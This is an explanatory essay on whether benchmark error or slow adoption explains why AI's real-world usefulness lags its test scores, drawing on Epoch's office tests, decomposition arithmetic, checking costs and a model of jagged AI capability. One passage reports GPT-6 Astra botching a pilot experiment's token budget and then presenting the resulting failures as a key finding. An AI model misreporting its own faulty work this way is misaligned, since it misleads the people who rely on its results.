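# Can Benchmark Error and Slow Adoption Be Told Apart as Explanations of AI's Usefulness Gap?

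## The gap between AI scores and AI usefulness, and two explanations for it

Companies that build AI report progress mostly as test scores, and by late 2026 many of those scores are close to perfect. The value that people and firms get from the same systems in everyday work has grown more slowly. The usefulness gap is the difference between the value one would expect from the scores and the value users get. One explanation is measurement error, which means that the tests overstate how well the systems do real work. Another is diffusion lag, which means that the systems can do the work, but people and organisations need years to put a new technology to use. The distinction matters to firms deciding whether to reorganise around AI now or wait for better models, and to anyone forecasting AI's effect on the economy.

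The gap can be seen within a single organisation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Much of the work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, also involves finding facts and making sense of them. In October, Epoch's staff reported what happened when they gave some of that work to six leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new hire would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

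In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead, meeting on average 65% of the items on the rubric that Epoch would use to grade an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had handed them in. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they may generate, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A test of finding facts on the web would not reveal a mistake like that, because it doesn't involve designing an experiment.

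The two percentages aren't directly comparable. BrowseComp counts right answers, Epoch's rubric gives partial credit, and only some of the 11 tasks involve much searching. Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have earned their points on the easier items. Still, there is a rough contrast between a nearly perfect score on BrowseComp and work on Epoch's tasks that always needed revision. Newer models did not change this. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tried six models on Epoch's tasks, including the two at the top of that index, and none met the standard for employees.

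### How a benchmark produces a score, and how the score can mislead

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that the word covers several things: a set of tasks, a rule for scoring them, a public comparison between models, and sometimes a threshold for a decision. To get a score, testers give the model each task and any tools the test allows, then grade its output. Grading is easy when there is an answer key or when the output is a program that testers can check by running it. Otherwise, a person or another model has to judge. The score is usually the share of tasks the model passes.

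The Remote Labor Index, one of the more demanding benchmarks, has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, each already completed by a paid professional. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

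The most common problem with benchmarks is that their tasks don't represent real work. Test makers prefer tasks that they can specify completely and grade easily, and a lot of real work can't be specified or graded that way. Even benchmarks that aim to measure economic value use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. High scores on them would therefore not imply that AI could do digital professions from end to end, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. This is consistent with Epoch's office test, in which the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from.

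Leaked answers can also inflate scores, because the text that models learn from may include a test's questions and solutions. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected such results, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leakage need not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Scores don't always fall on a fresh test, either. Epoch's researchers had Astra play the video game *Slay the Spire*, which has nearly a decade of online advice, and then its sequel, which came out this year. Mantell and Stewart give its win rate at the hardest setting as 17% in the old game and 35% in the new one. The sequel's hardest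 setting is easier, but memory alone can't have produced that result.

Automated grading can also inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models until its pass rate matched that of human judges, about 3%. On two newer models, the automated judge passed far more projects than human judges did, 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Claude Opus 4.8. Judging this work properly requires opening the files in professional software, which current AI agents do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

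Many tests also allow only one attempt per task, which can't show whether the model would succeed again. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A user who can quickly recognise a good answer can keep trying and get close to 99.2%. But the 88.0% figure may overstate how useful Astra is to someone who needs the job done right every time. If Astra had an independent 88% chance of success at each attempt on every task, it would get all four attempts right on only about 60% of tasks. Epoch's office test also gave one attempt, so it has the same limitation.

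Benchmark errors can also understate a model's ability. A model takes a test inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and lets it act in steps, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one model's scores on the same set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, differed by 37 points between two set-ups.

A benchmark can still be a decent guide to which model is better, even if it is a poor guide to whether any of them is good enough, which is the question behind the usefulness gap. Koyejo describes a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues wrote new questions for ImageNet, a well-known test of recognising pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models finished in almost the same order. The judge that scored freelance work too generously also got the order right.

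### The bar exam and construct validity

A test with no leaks or grading errors can still be misleading. The standard example is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they practise. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking it, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practise law. As Narayanan puts it on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam puts heavy weight on subject knowledge, and little on the practical skills that are hard to examine in a standard format. Language models are best at retrieving memorised knowledge.

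The missing property is construct validity, which a test has if it measures what people take it to measure. The bar exam may have a good deal of it for law graduates and very little for a language model, because a graduate who knows the law that well has usually picked up other abilities, such as asking a client the right questions, while a model can have the knowledge without those abilities. More careful grading would not fix this, since the answers were right.

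Examiners also can't easily fix the problem by adding the missing skills to the exam. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear correct answers. Preparing a legal filing has no such answers, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate.

### Three meanings of "measurement error"

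People use "measurement error" for three different problems and easily switch between them when arguing about AI. Unless otherwise noted, the term here means a score that, like the bar exam result, misstates how well a system does the real work the score stands for.

Statisticians more often use "error" to mean random noise. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cites Anthropic's November figures for the Remote Labor Index, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. On 240 projects, that is a difference of one project. If a model's true success rate is 21%, chance in which projects the test includes will typically move its score by √(0.21 × 0.79 / 240), or about 2.6 points, so a half-point gap is too small to support any conclusion. Adding tasks reduces this noise but doesn't correct a misleading score, just as adding questions to a bar exam doesn't turn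 it into a test of legal practice.

When economists speak of measurement error, they sometimes mean output that national statistics miss. Gross domestic product records what people pay, so a free chatbot that saves someone an evening of form-filling adds almost nothing to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning the value to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year by early 2026. If statisticians miss much of that value, part of the apparent gap comes from errors in the economic accounts, and the AI tests could still be sound.

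### Each explanation at its strongest

If measurement error explains the gap, people have already tried the models and use them for what they are good for, and the additional usefulness suggested by the scores doesn't exist. Epoch's experience is good evidence for this explanation. Its staff study AI for a living, so ignorance of the technology can't be what holds them back, and they use a model when it meets their standard. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart from their test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch has already partly automated that step. But Epoch is a small office full of AI specialists, and a hospital or a bank would not adopt a model as quickly.

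The case for lag assumes that the scores are about right and attributes the gap to conditions outside the model. Economists distinguish adoption, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the spread of such decisions through society. Adoption can be quick but shallow. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, and that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Deeper use needs complementary investment, which is what adopters must spend on software, data, training, checking and reorganisation before a technology pays off. Much of what a firm's employees know is unwritten, and somebody has to put it into a form that a model can use. Even giving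 employees access to a model can require a decision. When OpenAI launched Astra, enterprise customers could not use it until an administrator enabled it. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and on this view there is no reason to expect offices to reorganise much faster.

Light use is also what we would see if the models were only good for light work. The two explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about the future. Suppose that developers stopped improving their models today, and that test scores suggest an office worker should be saving an hour a day when she actually saves ten minutes. If slow adoption is the whole explanation, her savings will keep growing for years as her firm connects its records, retrains people and drops procedures that made sense only without AI, until she saves about an hour. If benchmark error is the whole explanation, her savings might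 rise to twelve minutes as her last few colleagues learn to use the models well, then level off, because the models were never capable of saving her an hour.

Nobody can run this experiment, because the models keep improving. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025 to 15.8% for Fable 5, in results the Center for AI Safety published, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, in the November figures Hinchcliffe relays. If offices get more value from AI next year, the cause could be better models, better-prepared offices, or both.

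The two explanations may also be entangled. People adopt what they find succeeds consistently and predictably in actual use, so a weakness in the model can look like slowness in its users. Adopters who invest in tools, data and checking can also get better performance from the same model, so a model can look weak because its users have been slow to make those investments. How much this matters depends on whether "separable" means that the two explanations can be defined, changed, added up or estimated independently.

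## What it would mean to separate the two explanations

"Separable" has at least four meanings, so people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether measurement error and diffusion lag are separable. In the least demanding sense, they are separable if we can define each without mentioning the other. Measurement error is about how well a system works and diffusion lag is about how soon people use it, so the definitions don't overlap, provided that any reliability figure comes with a description of the tools and instructions around the model.

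"Separable" may also mean that somebody could change one without interfering with the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* makes this idea precise with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of an intervention. An intervention replaces one mechanism in a system and leaves the others intact, though their outputs can still change. For example, if a developer makes a model more reliable and more people use it as a result, the mechanism behind adoption is intact because people are applying their old standards to a better product. Investment by adopters is harder to fit in, because a firm that connects a model to its records may raise both reliability and use with a single act.

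A forecaster can say that 40% of the gap is measurement error and 60% is lag only if the two add up to the gap and their shares don't depend on how they are calculated. Economists often ask a different question, which is whether data could tell the two explanations apart. They call this identification, and Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for its varieties.

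Two causes can be separable in one sense but not in another. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics paper first published in 1974, imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one lays bricks while the other prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar makes no sense. Neither man then has a definite share of the wall, even though the two jobs are easy to define, a foreman could replace either man, and anyone can watch how well each of them works. When both men lay bricks, each does have a definite share, but someone who arrives after they finish can't tell what it is.

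Lewontin criticized the question of how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment. He thought people confused it with the question of which of two mutually exclusive causes is at work. People can confuse the same two questions when they try to explain the usefulness gap. It makes sense to ask whether a person who doesn't use AI tried it and found it unreliable or never tried it. But the gap as a whole usually has both causes, and they affect each other.

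### Why the shares depend on the order of correction

In an invented example, a firm has tasks that it could give to an AI model, and the model's test score implies that it would do 90% of them properly. If the firm used the model for all of them, the value would be 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that AI does every task properly. In actual use, the model succeeds only 60% of the time. Employees use it for only 30% of their tasks, though they would use it for 80% if it succeeded 90% of the time. The firm therefore gets a value of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the gap is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72.

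The share of the gap assigned to each explanation depends on which one we account for first. We can correct the score first. If the firm still used the model for everything, lowering reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the value by 0.3, which is 42% of the gap, and the other 58% would be assigned to slow adoption. Or we can account for adoption first. If the model were as reliable as its score suggests, employees would use it for 80% of tasks and get a value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so slow adoption reduces the value by 0.18, or 25% of the gap. Correcting the score then lowers both reliability and adoption, which reduces the value by another 0.54, so measurement error accounts for the remaining 75% of the gap.

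Both calculations are correct, but they start from different hypothetical situations, one in which everybody uses the model as it really is and one in which the model is as good as its score. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares this kind of problem to making instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. The usual method gives all the credit to whichever one you add second.

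Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that the shares are the same in every order if and only if the factors don't interact. When they do interact, he recommends reporting the interaction as a separate item. In the example, 42% of the gap would come from the score alone, 25% from adoption alone, and 33% from the two together. A forecaster who wanted only two numbers could average the two orders, which would give measurement error 58%. But *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) objects that an average like this can hide differences that matter to a researcher. Measurement error would get 58% whether the two orders gave 42% and 75% or both gave 58%.

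Part of the trouble is that value is adoption multiplied by reliability, and logarithms turn this product into a sum. The expected value is 5 times the realised value, and the overstated reliability accounts for a factor of 1.5. Since log 1.5 is 25% of log 5, measurement error's share is 25%. If adoption is 0.3 whatever the reliability, this share is the same in both orders. If adoption responds to reliability, as in the example, the share is 25% or 86%, depending on the order. Logarithms can't remove this difference, because it arises from people using a model less when it fails more. The table gives measurement error's share under each method.

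| Method | Adoption responds to reliability | Adoption is 0.3 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shares, score first | 42% | 42% |
| Plain shares, adoption first | 75% | 13% |
| Logarithms, score first | 25% | 25% |
| Logarithms, adoption first | 86% | 25% |

The firm in the example probably cares less about shares than about what it would gain from each remedy. A model that really succeeded 90% of the time would raise the value from 0.18 to 0.72, a gain of 0.54. Using the present model for everything would raise it to 0.6, a gain of 0.42. Those gains are well defined, but they add up to 0.96, more than the whole gap. Lewontin warned geneticists against using shares as a guide to remedies. Even if a trait is entirely heritable in some population, a simple change in the environment may alter it completely.

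### How the cost of checking turns reliability into adoption

The example assumed that employees use a model with reliability 0.6 much less than one with 0.9. The time needed to check the model's work can explain this difference. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a task. The AI takes almost no time, but the person must check its work and do the task from scratch if the AI has failed. If r is the AI's reliability and c is the checking time in minutes, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − r) × 60. That is less than 60 minutes only if r is greater than c/60.

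With 40 minutes of checking, AI pays only above a reliability of 0.67. With 15 minutes, it pays above 0.25. At 0.6, using AI takes 64 minutes on average with the slow check and 39 with the quick one, so a better checking tool turns refusal into adoption with no change in the model. We could call the missing tool a complementary investment and blame lag. But a model with a reliability of 0.7 would also have been worth using, even with the slow check. Either improvement would have been enough, and nothing in the arithmetic picks out one of them as the real cause. (The calculation also assumes that people know how reliable the model is, which they often don't.)

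OpenAI's researchers did the same calculation with real data in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing the AI's version took 109. A professional who tries the AI once, then does the task by hand if it fails, therefore saves time only if the AI succeeds on more than about 27% of tasks. The researchers counted a success when another expert preferred the AI's work to the professional's. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so a professional using it this way would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. The speed would have been 1.02 times normal with o4-mini, which succeeded 29.1% of the time, and 1.12 times normal with GPT-5, which succeeded 39.0% of the time.

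Retrying doesn't help a model below the threshold, because each attempt needs another review. With unlimited attempts, GPT-4o's figure falls to 0.46, while GPT-5's rises to 1.39. These models are all old now, but the arithmetic applies to any model. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o would have saved time if a review had taken less than about 49 minutes. The standard for success was strict, since work that loses to a professional's may still be usable. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but subpar. But the calculation leaves out the harm done by catastrophic failures, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures by the experts' ratings.

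People also differ in how well they check AI's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate to AI and how much effort to put into checking it. For a given checking effort, the benefit rises or falls in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can therefore change the best choice from one to the other.

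A worker can also rationally delegate without checking, even when this hurts the employer. In the paper's illustrative figures, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. A worker who caught every AI error and redid those tasks would reach 91%. Heavy use of a model is thus weak evidence that the model is reliable, since the heaviest users may include people who don't look closely at the results.

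*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that the human capacity to check AI's work now limits growth, rather than intelligence. If that is right, AI could become much more useful without any new models. How fast this happens would depend on why checking is hard. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms assemble AI services, argues that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, it should get easier as those tools improve. But some work takes professional judgment to evaluate, and tools may help less there.

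### How small errors compound

A small error in measuring a model's success rate on each step can become a large error in estimating how often it completes a job with many steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never corrects a mistake, then it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as a starting point. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a ten-step job about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes the job only about 60% of the time.

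Those are the two reliabilities in the invented example. A test that overstated success at a single step by four points would overstate success at the ten-step job by 30 points. For a person who needs 40 minutes to check the work, that error would also be the difference between using AI and refusing it. An observer who saw the refusal and knew that the test was only four points off might well blame slow adoption.

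Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with a number for each, then had them look up one word after another and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect at the first step, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy per turn fell as the job went on. Sinha and colleagues also planted errors in the record of earlier turns and showed that models make more mistakes after seeing their own. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go.

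*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". If errors don't compound independently, their effect isn't necessarily milder. Long runs may go fine or go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet predict which.

The software around a model also affects its reliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps so that the model makes fewer errors at each one. An adopter who redesigns a process this way gets higher reliability from the same model, and by the same formula even a small improvement per step can make a large difference over a long job.

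### One level of use fits many explanations

Suppose we don't know a model's true reliability and can see only how much people use it. Take the 60-minute tasks again, with checking times spread evenly from zero to some maximum. People use AI whenever it saves time, so at a reliability of 0.6 they use it for tasks that take less than 36 minutes to check. If the longest check takes 120 minutes, that is 30% of tasks. But use would also be 30% if reliability were 0.9 and the longest check took 180 minutes, or if reliability were 0.3 and the longest check took 60. A test score of 0.9 could therefore be exactly right or three times too high. Measuring use more accurately would not help, because a single usage figure can't determine both reliability and the longest checking time.

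The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systems like these observationally equivalent, meaning that they fit the same data and differ only in what would happen if somebody intervened. Here, timing the checks would be enough to tell them apart, because with a maximum of 120 minutes only a reliability of 0.6 fits. Researchers can also avoid the problem by running trials that assign access to AI at random, so that the results don't depend on who chose to use it.

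Comparisons between what AI could do and what people do with it often lack this second piece of information. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks but in practice affect 33%. The 61-point difference is due to slow adoption if the 94% is right, but if the 94% is too high, some of the difference comes from overestimating what the models can do, and we can't tell how much from the usage figure.

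*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) improves on a theoretical estimate by testing AI agents on scenarios based on a US database of occupational tasks. It finds that adoption is lower than the share of scenarios an agent can complete correctly. But the agents worked partly with simulated tools, and the adoption figures come from chats with older models, so the estimates of both capability and adoption could be inaccurate.

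Even the level of use depends on how it is measured. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. An estimate of reliability or friction based on the adoption rate would therefore change with the figure used.

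### Where separation works

The two explanations are easier to separate where adoption doesn't depend on reliability. The clearest case is a legal ban. If the law forbids AI in some kind of work, a better model won't change how much people use it there, and researchers can study its reliability in a trial, separately from people's choices. A partial ban can give fixed shares. If a regulator let firms use AI for 30% of cases and they used the whole allowance, adoption would be 0.3 whatever the reliability, and measurement error's share in logarithms would be 25% in either order. Legislators may keep a ban because they think AI is unreliable, so the ban itself may respond to reliability over the years, though probably not over a few months.

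Researchers can also separate the two explanations where investment is fixed in the short run. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes the economist Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, though the parts affect one another in the long run. An office may be like this, because a firm can switch to a new model in a day but takes much longer to connect its records and retrain its staff. If the firm gives the new model the same tasks and tools, any change in the quality of the work comes from the model, apart from chance. Epoch's office test came close to this when newer models tried its tasks and still fell short of the standard for employees. A firm could also keep its old model while it improves its tools.

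Such experiments measure the effect of one change from one starting point, and the effect may be quite different from another. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.6 saves six minutes per task for a person who needs 15 minutes to check the AI's work. It saves nothing for a person who needs 40 minutes, because AI would not be worth using at either level of reliability.

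## A model in which users cannot see where AI fails

The firm's AI in the earlier example succeeded equally often at everything, but real systems are much less even. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts an experiment with 758 consultants, in which those who used an AI did much better than those who didn't on tasks it could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. The experimenters called the boundary between such tasks a "jagged frontier", and "jagged" is now the usual word for an AI that does one task very well and fails at a similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic theory in which users' inability to see that boundary leads to both misleading test scores and slow adoption.

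### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans starts by comparing an AI to a bridge. The supports are what the AI knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which get less reliable as the span gets longer. The spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure, but would be right to refuse it.

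Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It is also why someone who reaches a bus stop at a random time tends to arrive during one of the longer gaps between buses.

If the builder doubles the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span the walker experiences is 3.4 metres, well within the limit. The walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and 3.4 metres is still 1.36 times the engineer's average. Gans concludes that making an AI bigger improves its reliability without changing the relative unevenness, which may be why surprising failures persist as scores rise.

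The placement of new supports also matters. Adding one in the middle of each 8-metre span gives spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, while adding one in the middle of each 2-metre span gives 1, 1 and 8. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres in both cases, but the walker's is 3.6 in the first and 6.6 in the second. A developer whose customers look only at the engineer's average has no reason to prefer the first.

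### From spans to an adoption threshold

The full model replaces the bridge with a line of tasks. Each point x on the line is a task with a correct numerical answer, Y(x). The difference between the answers to two tasks a distance d apart is random, with mean zero and variance d (Brownian motion), so nearby tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, but users don't know where these points are. For a task between two of these points, the AI's guess lies on the straight line connecting their answers.

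If a task lies between two known points, at distance a from one and b from the other, the expected squared error of the guess, σ², is ab/(a + b). In a gap of length X, this error is zero at the ends, rises to X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6. In a gap of length 8, for example, the error is 0.875 one unit from either end and 2 in the middle.

The average gap is 1/λ. But a task's chance of falling in a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is the mean of X² divided by the mean of X. This is 34/5 = 6.8 for the bridge and 2/λ, twice the average gap, for randomly scattered points. For those points, the average error across tasks is a sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ), but a benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give 1/(6λ).

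Gans sets the user's net benefit from using the AI on a task at 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the AI's error on the task and q is the error at which the user breaks even. The benefit from not using it is zero. q is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to check. A "blind" user, who can't tell which tasks the AI does well, has to use it for every task or none, and uses it if q is at least 1/(3λ).

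This user knows the average error in real use, but a manager who relied on the benchmark's figure would adopt the AI as soon as q reached 1/(6λ). If q lies between the two thresholds, the manager buys a tool that does more harm than good when employees use it for everything. Unevenness can therefore cause too much adoption as well as too little.

### What it is worth to see the failures

A blind user who refuses the AI also gives up the tasks it does well. Gans compares this user with a "calibrated" one, who sees σ² for each task in advance and uses the AI only where σ² is at most q. With q = 1, a calibrated user would use the AI throughout any gap of length 4 or less, but only within about 1.2 units of either end of a gap of length 8. Real tools give users rough indications of σ², such as confidence scores and links to sources.

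The table uses Gans's formulas with q = 1. Values are averages per task, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. A value of zero means the person doesn't use the AI.

| Average gap | Value a benchmark reader expects | Value to a blind user | Value to a calibrated user | Gain from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
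| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Help with spotting failures is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to use without it. When the average gap falls from 8 to 4, the blind user still doesn't adopt the AI and so gains nothing, while the calibrated user's value nearly doubles. In this range, a better AI and better knowledge of its failures are complements, because each makes the other more valuable. Once the average gap reaches 3, the blind user adopts and the two become substitutes. Further improvements to the AI remove some of the errors that a calibrated user would have avoided anyway, and by the last row calibration is almost worthless.

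Calibration can raise or lower use. With an average gap of 4, it raises the share of tasks given to the AI from none to about half. With an average gap of 2, it lowers the share from 100% to 78%, and the user is better off.

### Why learning is slow

People have to find out where an AI works by trying it and checking the results. Gans proves that after t tests, a user's greatest remaining uncertainty about the AI's error on any task is at most roughly proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most the user could learn from t tests. This uncertainty falls faster in a narrow job with standard templates than in open-ended work, because the user can learn more about other tasks from each result, so γ grows more slowly. Under one of Gans's assumptions about how similar tasks are, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in two ways, and 64 times as many if they differ in ten.

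The theorem guarantees that uncertainty falls at least this fast if the user always tests the AI where they are least sure of it. Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the theorem doesn't rule out faster learning. A better reason to expect slow learning is that few people test this way. Such testing takes time and can do harm in high-stakes work.

Cautious users give the AI only the tasks they are confident it can do, so they get feedback only on those. Gans shows that if each result is informative only about nearby tasks, some users never discover improvements on more distant tasks because they never try the AI on them. An accountant who stopped giving an AI currency conversions after it got one wrong would get no sign that its successor does them well. Improvements close to the tasks the accountant still delegates are easier to discover, because good results on those tasks raise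 confidence in nearby ones.

People stay in the trap only if they learn solely from their own use. Real accountants can also learn from colleagues, and a published score for currency conversion could get them out, though an overall score would not. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting each new model on the tasks earlier models couldn't do, as Epoch did with its office tasks. Gans also assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything. If updates sometimes do, users would also need to keep rechecking the tasks they thought were safe.

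### One cause behind both explanations

The second row of the table shows a usefulness gap between the 0.33 per task that the benchmark implies and the nothing that the blind user gets. Measurement error can explain more than the whole gap, because using the AI for everything would actually be worth −0.33. Slow learning can also explain most of it, since a user who knew where the AI works would get 0.26. Both claims are true of the same AI and user because the first is about using the AI for everything and the second is about using it selectively.

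If the known points are evenly spaced and the average gap is still 4, the average error in use falls to the benchmark's figure, and no task has an error above the user's limit. The user has nothing to learn about where the AI fails, so they adopt it immediately and get exactly the 0.33 that the benchmark implied. In this example, the uneven spacing caused both the misleading score and the delay.

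The two effects still have separate remedies, since someone could show users where the AI fails without correcting the benchmark's weights, or the reverse. But there is no single right way to divide the 0.33 between the two effects.

The learning effect also depends on the failures having a pattern. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models an AI whose skill varies at random from task to task, so users cannot learn where it works. On average, their behaviour then follows the same equations as it would with an AI of constant but somewhat lower skill. For example, if loss is the squared distance from a perfect skill of 1, an AI with a skill of 1 on half its tasks and 0.5 on the rest is equivalent to one with a constant skill of 0.65, even though the first AI's average skill is 0.75. A benchmark that reported this average would overstate the AI's equivalent skill, but experience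 would not help users choose better tasks.

### Whether benchmarks really give every gap equal weight

The factor of two between the benchmark's error and the user's is the least secure part of the model. Nobody can see the gaps in an AI's knowledge, so test makers can't sample them equally. GLUE, an early test of language understanding, averages its task scores regardless of how often people need each task. But Chatbot Arena has people submit their own prompts and choose between answers, which is closer to real use. The factor also depends on how much gap lengths vary, and in general it is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of gap lengths divided by their mean. CV is 0 for even spacing, 0.6 for the bridge and 1 for randomly scattered points. Gans notes that standard leaderboards don't reveal CV for real systems.

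A more doubtful assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Developers have good reason to improve their models on what customers ask for, so the known points are probably denser where most of the work is. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a condition instead of a fixed factor, which is that losses in use exceed the benchmark's exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the AI handles worst. If an AI gets 5% of routine letters and 30% of contracts wrong, a benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 17.5%. That would understate the error rate for a firm whose work is 80% contracts (25%) and overstate it for one whose work is 80% letters (10%). Gans recommends publishing scores by category so that each firm can apply its own weights, but these scores can't show unevenness within a category.

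Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for that finer unevenness in neural networks small enough to test on every possible board of an artificial game. Each board had weights in five slots, and the total in the first slot put the board in a low, middle or high category. The network predicted the next board's category from the current and earlier boards. Its average error was tiny, but on some specially built sequences its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. These errors clustered on boards near the cutoffs between categories, in a narrow band that holds 930 of the 24,435 possible boards. This supports the idea that a good average can hide local failures. Gans's model scatters failures at random, but in this game someone who knew the cutoffs could have guessed where to look. Whether large models fail in the same way is still untested.

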